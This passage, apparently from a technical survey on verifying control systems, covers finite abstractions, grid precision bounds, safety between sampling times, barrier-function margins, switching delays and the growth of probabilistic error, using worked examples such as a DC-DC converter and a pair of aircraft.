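$$V(x',q') \le V(x',z) + \gamma(\eta) \le e^{-\kappa\tau}\,V(x,q) + \gamma(\eta)$$

This is the error recursion again, with $V$ in place of the distance. Since $V(x,q) \le \underline{\alpha}(\varepsilon)$ and $\gamma(\eta) \le (1-e^{-\kappa\tau})\,\underline{\alpha}(\varepsilon)$, the right-hand side is at most $\underline{\alpha}(\varepsilon)$, so $x'$ and $q'$ are partners too. The same inequality holds whichever system moves first, so it proves both conditions 2 and 3. For the starting states, a state within η of a grid point has a $V$ of at most $\overline{\alpha}(\eta)$, and the other term in the minimum keeps this bound from exceeding $\underline{\alpha}(\varepsilon)$.

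For an incrementally stable system with a common $V$, each choice of ε and τ therefore has some η that works. A computer finds the successors by simulating one trajectory from each grid point in each mode. If the simulation has an error of up to $e$, the condition has to hold for $\eta + e$ instead of η.

### A safety controller for a power converter

Girard and colleagues test the method on a boost DC-DC converter, a circuit that raises a direct-current voltage by flipping a switch. The state consists of the current in an inductor and the voltage on a capacitor, both in normalized units. Each of the two switch positions is a mode with its own linear dynamics. They multiply the voltage by five to improve numerical conditioning.

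Both modes share the Lyapunov function

$$V(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^{T} M (x-y)}, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} 1.0224 & 0.0084 \\ 0.0084 & 1.0031 \end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are about 1.0000 and 1.0255. Their square roots show that $V$ lies between 1 and 1.0127 times the ordinary distance, so $\underline{\alpha}(s) = s$ and $\overline{\alpha}(s) = \gamma(s) = 1.0127s$, as in the paper. The decay rate κ is 0.014. With a time step of 1 and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires

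$$\eta \le \frac{(1 - e^{-0.014}) \times 0.05}{1.0127} \approx 0.00069$$

The precision is about 73 times coarser than the grid because the converter removes only about 1.4 per cent of the accumulated error at each step. Rounding errors therefore build up over many steps before the decay balances them.

Girard uses these settings to keep the current between 1.1 and 1.6 and the rescaled voltage between 5.4 and 5.9. These ranges form a square, and shrinking it by 0.05 on every side leaves a smaller square with sides of 0.4. In two dimensions the grid spacing is $\sqrt{2}\,\eta$, or about 0.00097, so 412 points fit along each side, giving the 169,744 states that Girard reports. The deletion procedure finishes after two iterations, and the resulting controller keeps the converter in the original square at every sampling time. In many states the controller allows both modes, and in the simulated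 run it changes mode only when it has to.

To see how conservative this controller is, Girard repeats the computation with the square enlarged by 0.05 instead of shrunk. This takes 383,161 states and four iterations. No safe controller for the original square could use an action that the second controller forbids, so the best possible controller lies between the two.

A shorter time step requires a finer grid for the same ε. With a step of 0.5, the error has half as long to shrink between roundings, so η has to be about half as large and the grid has four times as many points. Girard and colleagues used this shorter step, for which ε is 145 times η. On their coarser grid, ε was 2.6, although the target range for the rescaled voltage was only 0.1 wide, and they say that model has no practical use. A grid 100 times finer in each direction reduced ε to 0.026. It had 642,001 states, and the whole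 computation took less than a minute in MATLAB.

The system must wait at least two time units between switches of its two spiralling modes, so the model has to record how long ago the last switch happened. The model has 7,696,008 states and a precision of 0.34. In the model, the controller avoids a rectangle 3 units wide and 2 high. Because of the 0.34 precision, the guarantee for the real system covers only the middle of that rectangle, an area 2.32 wide and 1.32 high. To protect the whole rectangle, an engineer would have to enlarge the obstacle by 0.34 on each side before computing the controller.

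### What remains without stability

Without incremental stability, engineers can still use a one-way relation. The main quantity is then the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a function's value can change per unit change in its input. If the map $f$ for one time step has Lipschitz constant $L$, two states at distance $d$ are at most $Ld$ apart after the step. For a differential equation whose right-hand side has Lipschitz constant $K$, $L$ is at most $e^{K\tau}$ for a step of length $\tau$. Many functions have a Lipschitz constant only on a bounded region. For instance, $x^2$ has Lipschitz constant 20 between −10 and 10 but none on the whole line.

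For a cell of half-width $h$, the covering rule therefore needs a radius of $Lh$ around the point where the centre lands. The concrete state is then always in the current cell of some abstract run, so the distance between matched states never grows, but the number of cells the system might be in grows. For the doubling map, one cell leads to 3 possible cells after one step, 7 after two and 15 after three.

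The number of successors to check grows exponentially with dimension. With $K = 3$ and a time step of 1, the factor $e^{3}$ is about 20, and the image of a cell can touch 22 cells along each axis. A cell can therefore have 484 successors in two dimensions and more than 100 million in six.

A controller can stop this growth. The one in the previous section keeps the doubling map in three cells forever, although the map has no approximately bisimilar finite model. The weakness of the one-way relation is that a failed search for a controller does not show whether no safe controller exists or the grid is just too coarse.

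### When a finer grid must succeed

Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, proves that refinement eventually works if some controller succeeds with a margin to spare. The theorem assumes that states and inputs come from closed, bounded sets and that $f$ is locally Lipschitz. It does not assume stability. Consider the system with an added disturbance:

$$x' = f(x,u) + w, \qquad |w| \le \delta$$

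For any two disturbance levels $\delta_1 < \delta_2$, Liu constructs a finite abstraction that lies between the two disturbed systems. A controller that tolerates $\delta_2$ and meets a slightly tighter specification yields a controller for the abstraction, which yields a controller for the real system that tolerates $\delta_1$. Therefore, if such a safe controller exists for some $\delta_2 > 0$, setting $\delta_1 = 0$ guarantees that some finite grid will produce a safe controller for the undisturbed system.

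A fine grid adds only a little uncertainty. Let the cells have width $w$. Another state in the same cell as $x$ lands within $Lw$ of $f(x,u)$, and the cell where it lands may extend a further $w$. So every next state that the abstraction allows is within $(L+1)w$ of the true next state, plus small errors from rounding the inputs and enclosing the image. If the total is below $\delta_2$, a disturbance of size at most $\delta_2$ could also have caused any transition in the abstraction.

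The three-cell controller for the doubling map takes any state between −0.75 and 0.75 to one between −0.5 and 0.5, so it tolerates disturbances of up to 0.25. Since $L = 2$, any grid with cells no wider than 0.25/3, or about 0.083, must yield a safe controller, wherever the cell boundaries lie. The grid in the previous section had cells six times as wide, and it worked because its cell boundaries were in convenient places.

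The map that reverses the sign of the state has no margin. A disturbance that always pushes outward, however weak, eventually carries the state past 10. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this map, and the finer grid in the previous section succeeded only because its cells were symmetric about 0.

A margin against disturbances also covers sensor error. Liu shows that a controller designed to tolerate a disturbance of δ can tolerate a sensor error of up to $\delta/(L+1)$ if the specification is tightened by the size of that error. For the three-cell controller this gives 0.25/3, or 1/12, the same limit as the direct calculation.

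In practice, nobody knows the margin in advance, so an engineer who keeps refining the grid without success cannot tell whether to continue. Fixing $\delta_2$ beforehand does give a definite answer, because failure on the corresponding grid proves that no controller tolerates a disturbance of $\delta_2$. But a controller that tolerates only smaller disturbances may still exist. Liu also leaves aside the amount of computation required, which can be enormous. With $L = 2$ and a margin of 0.01, a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs 300 cells along each axis, or about 700 trillion in all. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) extends this kind of completeness to systems with random disturbances.

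Logic has a similar result that does not involve a grid. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) considers statements about real numbers in which every variable has a bounded range, such as the statement that a system stays safe for a fixed number of steps. For any δ > 0, the paper's algorithm determines either that the statement is true or that a version stricter by δ is false. In the first case the system is safe, and in the second, a numerical perturbation controlled by δ would make it unsafe.

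The algorithm turns the statement into one number by replacing "and" and "for all" with a minimum, and "or" and "there exists" with a maximum. The statement is true if this number is above zero, and its stricter version is false if the number is below δ. A computer cannot always decide whether a real number is exactly zero, but it can compute this number to within about δ/4 and compare the result with δ/2.

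For the claim that the doubling map keeps every starting point with $|x| \le r$ inside $|x| \le 1$ for three steps, the safety margin is $1 - 8r$. With δ = 0.01 and $r = 0.1$, the margin is 0.2 and the algorithm reports that the system is safe. With $r = 0.1249$, the margin is 0.0008, which is below δ, and the algorithm raises a false alarm even though the system is still safe. With $r = 0.13$, the margin is negative and the alarm is correct.

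Gao and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable unless the ranges are bounded and the method allows the tolerance δ. When both conditions hold and the statement includes Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### The largest admissible cell for monotone systems

Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026) report in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* that incrementally stable systems had been the only known class with complete abstractions. When an abstraction is complete, a failed search for a controller proves that none exists. They object that completeness for a disturbed version of a system does not settle whether a controller exists for the original, and they offer a method for monotone systems, whether stable or not. In a monotone system, raising the state, the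 input or the disturbance never lowers any part of the next state. Traffic is an example, since more cars on a road now do not mean fewer cars later.

Saoud and colleagues build two abstractions on the same grid. One follows only the upper corner of each cell and the other only the lower corner, both under the largest disturbance. Because the system is monotone, no state in the cell can end up above the successor of the upper corner, so a controller that works on the upper-corner abstraction also works on the real system. If no controller works on the lower-corner abstraction, none exists for the real system either. When only the lower-corner abstraction has a controller, the result is inconclusive and the grid has to be finer.

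This works only for specifications that remain satisfied when values go down. Keeping a queue below a limit qualifies. The requirement $|x| \le 1$ does not, because lowering −0.9 to −1.1 violates it. (The method also has a mirror image for requirements that remain satisfied when values go up.)

The cell size follows from how strongly each variable affects the others. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be an upper bound on the derivative of the $i$-th component of $f$ with respect to $x_j$, and let $w_j$ be the largest side of a cell along axis $j$. The opposite corners of a cell are then at most $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} w_j$ apart in component $i$ after one step. Saoud and colleagues prove that if

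$$\delta_i \ge \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, w_j \quad \text{for every } i$$

and the upper-corner abstraction has no controller, then no controller exists for the system with a disturbance of up to $\delta_i$ in each component and a specification tightened by the cell size. The largest cell that satisfies the inequality is thus the coarsest grid with this guarantee.

Suppose that in each time step one road segment keeps 80 per cent of its cars and passes the other 20 per cent to a second segment, which keeps 90 per cent of its own. For a tolerance of one car in each segment, a grid cell with sides $w_1$ and $w_2$ must satisfy $0.8w_1 \le 1$ and $0.2w_1 + 0.9w_2 \le 1$. A square cell can have sides of at most 0.91. A cell of 1.25 by 0.83 also satisfies both conditions and covers 26 per cent more area, so the grid needs fewer cells.

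The doubling map is monotone too, with $\alpha = 2$, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows cells 0.025 wide. But no cell size gives an approximate bisimulation of that map, for any ε. The results differ because δ here is a disturbance that can act again at every step, whereas ε limits how far apart two trajectories can get over the whole run.

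## What can happen between two time steps

The bounds in the previous section compare the concrete system with its abstraction at the sampling times. The plant keeps moving between those times, and a proof about the sampled states does not restrict where it goes.

If a point travels round a circle once per second and a controller reads its position once per second, every reading is the same, so the point never moves in the sampled model. The covering rule gives each cell only itself as a successor, and model checking proves that a point starting at the top of the circle never reaches the bottom, although the real point does so every second. A finer grid does not help, because the abstraction already includes every transition of the sampled system.

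### A collision that no check records

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at 2,400 feet per second, a collision means coming within 500 feet, and an analysis checks the distance once per second. The aircraft are within 500 feet of each other for at most 0.42 seconds, the time it takes to cover 1,000 feet at that speed. If they collide head-on midway between two checks, both checks show a distance of 1,200 feet. With random timing, the checks miss 58 per cent of head-on collisions.

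To repair the analysis, note that every moment is within half a second of some check. In that time the distance can change by at most 1,200 feet. So if the aircraft ever come within 500 feet, the nearest check shows less than 1,700 feet. An analysis that finds at least 1,700 feet at every check therefore proves that there is no collision at any moment. In general, with a greatest relative speed $v$ and a time step $T$, the radius $r$ has to grow to

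$$r' = r + \frac{vT}{2}$$

If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, Pythagoras' theorem gives a smaller radius of 1,300 feet. The larger radius also covers aircraft that turn towards each other and away again between two checks.

The larger circle has more than eleven times the area of the original, so the analysis will reject many safe encounters. Checking ten times per second reduces the radius to 620 feet.

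### Adding the motion within a step

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, apply a similar correction to systems with neural-network controllers. They look for a forward-invariant set, which no trajectory leaves once it is inside. Their argument has four steps:

1. Find a set $I$ that the sampled system maps into itself.
2. Bound the actions that the controller can choose in $I$.
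3. Because a zero-order hold keeps each action constant, use this bound to compute a box $B$ that contains every possible displacement from the last sampled state during a step.
4. Check that no sum of a state in $I$ and a displacement in $B$ is unsafe.

The first step is to train an invertible neural network to change the coordinates so that a simple box is more likely to be invariant. A verification program then tries to prove that the box is invariant. This worked for all 45 test systems.

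But those proofs cover only the sampled states. Song and colleagues note that $B$ usually shrinks to nothing as the time step does, and say that for a small enough step the fourth check can be "empirically relaxed" to checking $I$ alone. Checking $I$ alone doesn't prove safety between samples, because if $I$ reaches the unsafe set, a trajectory may cross the boundary between samples however short the step. If there is a gap between the two sets, comparing it with $B$ is easy, so there is little reason to skip the check.

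The simplest bound on how far the state can move between two time steps is its greatest speed multiplied by the length of the step. If a set is invariant for the sampled states, a state that starts in it can get at most half that distance from the set between steps, because it is in the set at both steps.

Some errors grow in proportion to their own size, and then Grönwall's inequality gives a bound. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses it for a controller that only has an estimate of the state. If the estimation error $e$ grows at a rate of at most $Le + w$, then after a time $s$ it is at most

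$$e(0)\,e^{Ls} + \frac{w}{L}\left(e^{Ls} - 1\right)$$

With an initial error of 0.1, $L = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, the error can reach 0.177 after a tenth of a second. A guarantee that applies at the moment of sampling has to include a margin for this growth.

### Reachable tubes

A single displacement bound allows for motion in every direction, even when the plant can move in only one. A reachable tube, which encloses the reachable set over a whole time interval, is tighter.

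*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) computes two boxes for each control period: a larger one containing every state the plant can visit during the period, and a smaller one containing every state it can be in at the end. The program compares the larger box with the unsafe set and starts the next period from the smaller one. By induction, the larger boxes together contain every trajectory at every moment. The paper criticizes an earlier analysis of the same aircraft system as not fully sound because it checked only separate instants.

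A box around a curved path contains many states that the plant never visits, so each period is divided into ten parts, each with its own box. For the point on the circle, one box for the whole second contains the centre of the circle, but the ten smaller boxes leave it out.

In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) verify safety between time steps for controllers that are decision trees. Each test in such a tree checks whether one state variable is below a threshold, and the results determine the action. Their opening example is a quadrotor that is inside its safety corridor at every sample but leaves it between samples.

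A Taylor model, which is a polynomial in time plus an interval that bounds the error, represents the moving set of states. Evaluating the polynomial over the whole control period gives the tube, and evaluating it at the end gives the starting set for the next decision. If this set lies on both sides of a threshold, the program encloses it in a box, cuts the box in two, and follows each part under its own action. The enclosing boxes are the main source of error, and the error accumulates when the action changes often.

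| System | Control period | Tree | What the analysis proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 0.2 | 177 nodes, 8 actions | Stays in the corridor and reaches its end within 30 periods |
| Pole on a cart | 0.02 | 5 nodes, 2 actions | Pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright forever |
| Two-link swing | 0.2 | 7 or 9 nodes, 2 actions | Free end reaches the target height |

The result for the pole covers unlimited time because, at the start of some control period, all the states that matter to the tree's decisions lie inside sets the program has already explored. No new behavior can occur after that.

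The paper gives two run times for the quadrotor, 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. An earlier analysis of the neural network that the quadrotor's tree imitates took longer. It had to split the starting set into 16 parts, and each part took 10 to 59 minutes. For the pole, a general tool for hybrid systems completed four of the 25 control periods, then stalled when it first had to cut a set in two. The new method also failed in a first attempt to verify a controller that swings the pole up from a hanging position.

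*VESPA* (2026) also splits sets along the thresholds of a decision tree, but it does not cover continuous time, because it uses a function that maps the state at one time step directly to the state at the next. If that function describes a continuous plant, the proof still has to account for the motion within each step.

### Margins in barrier conditions

A controller can also enforce safety while it runs, with the help of a barrier function $h$ that is positive exactly at the unsafe states. The controller chooses only actions that satisfy

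$$\dot{h} \le \alpha(-h)$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If this holds at every moment, the state never crosses.

Meeting the condition at each sample does not guarantee safety between samples. Suppose a robot's speed towards a wall, in metres per second, may be at most three times its distance from the wall in metres. At 1 metre away, it may move at 3 metres per second. A robot that updates its speed continuously slows down and never reaches the wall, but one that holds its speed for half a second would travel 1.5 metres, so it hits the wall. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) calls such violations "inter-sampling effects".

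Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, subtract a margin ν from the right-hand side and check the stricter condition at each sample. In one version, the margin is

$$\nu = l\,T\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the greatest speed of the state and $l$ bounds how fast the two sides of the condition can move apart per unit of distance. The state moves at most $T\Delta$ before the next sample, so the original condition holds throughout the step. If the robot's top speed is 3 metres per second, the margin is 3 × 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. The robot then has to stop 1.5 metres from the wall, which is the full distance it can travel in one step.

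Their best version requires only that $h$ never becomes positive. Let $\eta \ge 0$ be an upper bound on the second derivative of $h$, and let $h_k$ be its value at the last sample. At a time $s$ after the sample,

$$h \le h_k + s\,\dot{h}_k + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\eta$$

If the controller ensures that $\dot{h}_k \le -h_k/T - \tfrac{1}{2}T\eta$, this becomes

$$h \le \left(1 - \frac{s}{T}\right)h_k - \tfrac{1}{2}s(T-s)\,\eta$$

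If the state is safe at the start of a step, both terms stay zero or negative throughout the step. The robot holds a constant speed, so η is 0 and the robot may move at up to its distance from the wall divided by $T$. From 1 metre away, this limit is 2 metres per second, which takes the robot exactly to the wall by the end of the step.

The size of the margin matters in practice. Breeden and colleagues consider a wheeled vehicle that moves at up to 5 units per second and calculate how far each method keeps it from an obstacle in the best case.

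| Time step | Earlier exponential bound | Speed times step | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

Making the step ten times shorter reduces the distance tenfold in the third column and a hundredfold in the last. The exponential bound also gives a valid proof, but with a step of 0.1 it excludes the area around the obstacle and far beyond. In a simulation with this step, the vehicle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide. It got through with the second-derivative margin but stopped with the other methods.

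An engineer can instead accept small violations and plan for them. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding the action is small enough, the state stays within a slightly expanded safe set. The engineer can therefore design the barrier for a smaller set, chosen so that the expanded set still excludes every unsafe state. Disturbances and measurement errors each need their own margin. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) subtracts one margin for the disturbance and another proportional to the greatest possible distance between the true state and the last estimate.

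### An abstraction that keeps time continuous

*Robust approximate symbolic models for a class of continuous-time uncertain nonlinear systems* (Yu and Dimarogonas, 2021) discretizes space but not time. Its abstraction follows an ideal trajectory without disturbances and rounds it to a grid point. The grid point changes whenever the trajectory enters a new cell. A control interface uses the current states of the plant and the abstraction to turn the planned action into one applied to the plant, with the aim of keeping the two states close at every moment.

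A simple example shows how such an interface works. Let the plant be $\dot{x} = u + w$, with a disturbance $w$ of at most 0.5. The ideal trajectory $z$ follows the planned action $v$, so $\dot{z} = v$, and the grid point $q$ is always within 0.1 of $z$. Take the interface

$$u = v + 5(q - x)$$

The gap $e = x - z$ then satisfies $\dot{e} = -5e + 5(q - z) + w$. The last two terms add up to at most 1, so a gap that starts at 0.2 or less never exceeds 0.2. The plant therefore stays within 0.3 of the grid point, and a safety proof for the abstraction with a margin of 0.3 holds at all times.

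The correction can be as large as 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so if the actuator can deliver at most 2, the plan may use only 0.5. The interface also requires continuous measurement of the plant's state. A digital controller that reads the state at intervals brings the original problem back, although a fast inner loop can make the remaining error small.

### Events between samples

If a model of a hybrid system misses an event between two time steps, it can be wrong from then on. Suppose a relief valve on a tank opens at a pressure of 10 bar and then stays open. The pressure rises at 2 bar per second to 10.04 bar and falls again at the same rate, so it is above 10 bar for 0.04 seconds. A model that checks the pressure every tenth of a second may never open the valve. It would then describe a closed tank while the real one empties, and a margin that allows for motion within one step would not cover the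 difference.

The pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar in half a step, so whenever a sampled pressure is 9.9 bar or more, a sound model has to include one run in which the valve opens and another in which it does not. If the model uses a reachable tube, it has to include both runs whenever the tube touches the threshold. The extra runs may cause false alarms.

The hardest case is a trajectory that barely touches a threshold. If the pressure peaks at almost exactly 10 bar, a difference of 0.001 determines whether the valve opens. Two states that start within ε of each other can then end up in different modes, so an approximate bisimulation may not exist, however small the initial difference. For the two aircraft, a pass at a closest distance of 499 feet is inside the circle for only 0.026 seconds, and passes closer to the edge are even shorter. No sampling rate is high enough to detect every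 such pass with the original radius, but checking the samples against the enlarged radius detects them all.

Digital controllers are easier to handle in this respect because they change the action only at sampling times, so Schilling and colleagues need to compare the state with the tree's thresholds only at those times. Some missed events are harmless. The analysis by Clavière and colleagues ends when the other aircraft leaves sensor range, but it can detect this only at the end of a control period. It may therefore run longer than necessary, which cannot hide a collision.

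A physical model can also have infinitely many events in a finite time, which is known as Zeno behaviour. For example, if a ball falls from 5 metres, gravity is 10 metres per second squared, and each bounce halves the ball's speed, the ball lands after 1 second. The flights between bounces then last 1 second, 0.5 seconds, 0.25 seconds and so on, so all the bounces are over after 3 seconds. A program that moves from one bounce to the next never reaches the 3-second mark, so even a proof for every number of bounces leaves out everything after it. An argument about energy avoids this problem. Neither flight nor bouncing increases the ball's energy, so the ball can never rise above 5 metres. The model still needs a rule for what the ball does once it has stopped bouncing.

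### Actions that arrive late

A zero-order hold assumes that each new action takes effect exactly on time. A known delay can be part of the model, as in the work of Clavière and colleagues, where the command that the controller computes from one sample takes effect at the next. An unpredictable delay needs an error bound.

Kido, Sedwards and Hasuo (2017), in *Bounding Errors Due to Switching Delays in Incrementally Stable Switched Systems*, derive one from the same Lyapunov function $V$ that gives the grid error. Let each switch be up to $\delta_0$ late. During the delay, the real system is still in the old mode while the ideal one is in the new mode, and $V$ can grow at a rate of at most ν. For the rest of the step both are in the same mode, so $V$ shrinks at its usual rate κ, to at most $c = e^{-\kappa(\tau-\delta_0)}$ times its value:

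$$V_{k+1} \le c\,V_k + \nu\,\delta_0$$

The distance between the two systems therefore never exceeds the value $\varepsilon_1$ given by

$$\underline{\alpha}(\varepsilon_1) = \frac{\nu\,\delta_0}{1 - c}$$

The DC-DC converter example from the previous section uses a step of 0.5, a delay of up to 0.0005, ν = 0.41 and κ = 0.014. One late switch adds about 0.0002 to $V$, but the total error can reach 0.0294 because the converter corrects little of it in each step.

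If the abstraction also has a grid error of $\varepsilon_2$, the two errors add up, and the safe set has to shrink by $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ on every side. Kido and colleagues want to keep the rescaled voltage between 5.7 and 5.8, so the sum has to be below 0.05 and the grid error below 0.0206. The 642,001-state model in the previous section is too coarse, with a precision of 0.026.

The actual limit is much stricter, and the grid error would have to be below about 0.00015. Allowing for the delay leaves a voltage range 0.041 wide. By the converter's equations, the voltage falls by almost exactly this much in a single step with the switch on. The controller has to turn the switch on regularly to keep the current up, so the grid error can take up very little of the range. Halving the delay would allow a grid error of up to about 0.015.

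Real delays can be longer than the 0.1 per cent of the switching period assumed in the converter example. Kido and colleagues mention car networks with switching periods of 4 to 8 milliseconds and delays of up to 0.12 milliseconds, so the longest delay is at least 1.5 per cent of the period. At 1.5 per cent, the formula gives an error of 0.45, more than four times the width of the voltage range.

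The delay bound holds at every moment, but the grid bound holds only at the sampling times, so their sum still needs an allowance for motion within a step. This sum applies to a sequence of switches that the engineer fixes in advance. Kido and colleagues warn that if the controller instead reacts to measurements, the delay and grid errors may amplify each other, and the total could be much larger than their sum.

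## Probabilistic guarantees and how their error grows with time

The methods so far assume that disturbances stay within a given bound, and they require the controller to be safe against the worst case. Random disturbances such as gusts of wind may have no bound, or one so large that no controller can meet the requirement. Engineers who know how likely each disturbance is can prove a weaker claim, such as that the system stays safe with probability 0.99. The proof again uses a finite model, but the model's error is now an error in that probability.

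### Turning a random process into a finite one

In a Markov decision process, a controller picks an action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. *FAUST²* (Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) presents a tool that makes such a process finite. The tool divides the safe region into cells and picks a representative point in each. It then computes the probability of moving from that point to each of the other cells. It merges all unsafe states into one state that the model never leaves. If the actions form a continuous range, the tool divides that range too.

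A simple example comes from Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*. The state $x$ follows

$$x' = a x + \sigma w$$

where $w$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the safe region runs from 0 to 1. With $a = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, here are the probabilities for three states in the cell from 0.4 to 0.5:

| State | Lands between 0.3 and 0.4 | Leaves the safe region |
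|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.367 | 0.00069 |
| 0.45 | 0.381 | 0.00016 |
| 0.50 | 0.341 | 0.00003 |

If 0.45 is the representative point, the finite model uses the middle row for the whole cell. Starting from 0.40, the real system is over four times as likely to leave the safe region as the model predicts. Like the rounded models in earlier sections, this one is not sound on its own, and a proof that uses it needs an error bound.

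### What "safe with probability 0.99" means

The probability refers to a whole run of $N$ steps, from a given start and under a given controller. A probability of 0.99 means that, on average, the state is safe at every sampling time in 99 out of 100 such runs. This is much stricter than being safe with probability 0.99 at each step, which gives only a 0.37 probability of staying safe for 100 steps. To stay safe with probability 0.99 over 100 steps, which last ten seconds at ten steps per second, a system can fail with a probability of only about 0.0001 per step.

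Failures in the remaining one per cent of runs can result from how the controller minimizes cost, rather than from accidents. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated delivery robot that has to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 at the lowest cost. The standard method produces a controller that sometimes keeps the robot near the start and makes no attempt to reach the target, because a failed run has a low cost. In the simplest environment, the average cost was 0.96 for failed runs and 16.38 for successful ones. Schmid and colleagues instead minimize the cost of successful runs only, so that failures happen when the robot takes a risk on its way to the target.

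### How the error adds up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that, for every state $x$ in a cell with representative point $z$, the distributions of the next state from $x$ and from $z$ are at most ε apart. (Here ε is a probability, not a distance between trajectories.)

Fix a controller that chooses its action by the current cell. Let $V_k(x)$ be the real probability of staying safe from step $k$ to step $N$, and let $\hat V_k(x)$ be the model's value for the cell that contains $x$. Both are averages over the next state $y$, so their difference has two parts:

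$$V_k(x) - \hat V_k(x) = \int \big(V_{k+1}(y) - \hat V_{k+1}(y)\big)\,P(dy \mid x) \;+\; \int \hat V_{k+1}(y)\,\big(P(dy \mid x) - P(dy \mid z)\big)$$

The first part is at most the largest error at step $k+1$. The second is at most ε, because $\hat V_{k+1}$ always lies between 0 and 1. Each step therefore adds at most ε. At step $N$ the error is zero, so over the whole run

$$|V_0(x) - \hat V_0(x)| \le N\varepsilon$$

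With ε = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01 over 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because any two probabilities differ by at most 1. A slightly tighter bound, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ instead of $N\varepsilon$, is still 0.63 after 10,000 steps.

The actual error grows with time, not just the proven bound on it. Suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.0001 at each step and the model leaves this out. The model's safety probability is always 1, but the true one is 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. To keep the error to 0.01 over 10,000 steps (less than 17 minutes at ten steps per second), ε has to be 0.000001.

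### Cell size and the smoothness of the noise

The error per step depends on how quickly the distribution of the next state changes as the current state moves across a cell. Soudjani and colleagues assume that the probability density of the next state has a Lipschitz constant $h$ with respect to the current state. If a cell has diameter δ, the densities from two of its points differ by at most $h\delta$ everywhere. Adding this up over a region of volume $A$ gives an error of at most $h\delta A$ per step, and over $N$ steps

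$$N h \delta A$$

For the one-dimensional example, $h$ is about $0.242\,a/\sigma^2$. With $a = 1.2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and cells 0.00007 wide, Soudjani and Abate obtain an error bound of 0.020 for ten steps. At that width, a line of length 1 requires about 14,000 cells.

Less noise makes the bound worse. If σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, $h$ grows a hundredfold and the bound rises to 2. Without noise there is no density, so the method does not apply.

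The formula overestimates the error partly because it uses the steepest slope of the density everywhere, even where the density is almost flat. In the example with σ = 0.1, the exact total variation distance between the two ends of a cell is about 0.00034, about a sixth of the 0.0020 per step in the formula. Soudjani and colleagues reduce the overestimate by using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of cells and refining the grid only where the local error is large.

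Another approach treats the noise as an error in distance. *Symbolic models for stochastic control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues) builds a finite model from the noise-free trajectories and bounds the average distance between that model and the noisy system. The method does not assume stability, and the paper applies it to a jet engine model that lacks it. But this guarantee holds only up to a fixed time, and its precision cannot be finer than the paper's bound on how far the noise can move the system by then.

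A small average distance is also a weak basis for a safety proof. If the root-mean-square distance is 0.01 and the safety margin is 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality allows the distance to exceed the margin with probability 0.01 at each step. Over 100 steps, these probabilities can add up to 1.

### The bound for joint chance constraints

Schmid and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for controllers that minimize cost subject to a required safety probability. If the controller is safe with probability α on the grid, its safety probability on the continuous system is at least

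$$\alpha - N h A \delta$$

where $A$ is the volume of the safe region, for a regular grid. To guarantee α on the continuous system, an engineer therefore designs for $\alpha + NhA\delta$ on the grid. This is possible only if the error term is below $1 - \alpha$, or 0.01 for a guarantee of 0.99.

The controller keeps a running total of the cost so far. If it added up the exact costs, two runs through the same cells could lead to different actions. Instead, it adds the cost of each cell's representative point, so its actions depend only on the sequence of cells and past actions. The step-by-step argument above then applies.

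In the paper's own experiments, the bound is empty. The robot moves in a 10 by 10 square for 15 steps, with cells 0.2 wide and Gaussian noise of variance 0.025 in each direction. For this noise $h$ is about 24.4, and the diagonal of a cell is 0.28. The error term is then

$$15 \times 24.4 \times 100 \times 0.28 \approx 10{,}000$$

To bring it down to 0.01, the cells would have to be a million times narrower, and the grid would need more than two quadrillion of them. A sharper formula would not make this grid useful, because the exact total variation distance between opposite corners of a cell is 0.63, and even that value gives an uninformative bound after two steps.

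Schmid and colleagues instead measure the safety of their controllers with 1,000 simulated runs. This gives an estimate accurate to about 0.03 for a probability near 0.6, but not a proof. They also estimate the transition probabilities used in the computation from 500 simulated steps per action, which adds an error the theorem does not cover.

### Intervals instead of an error term

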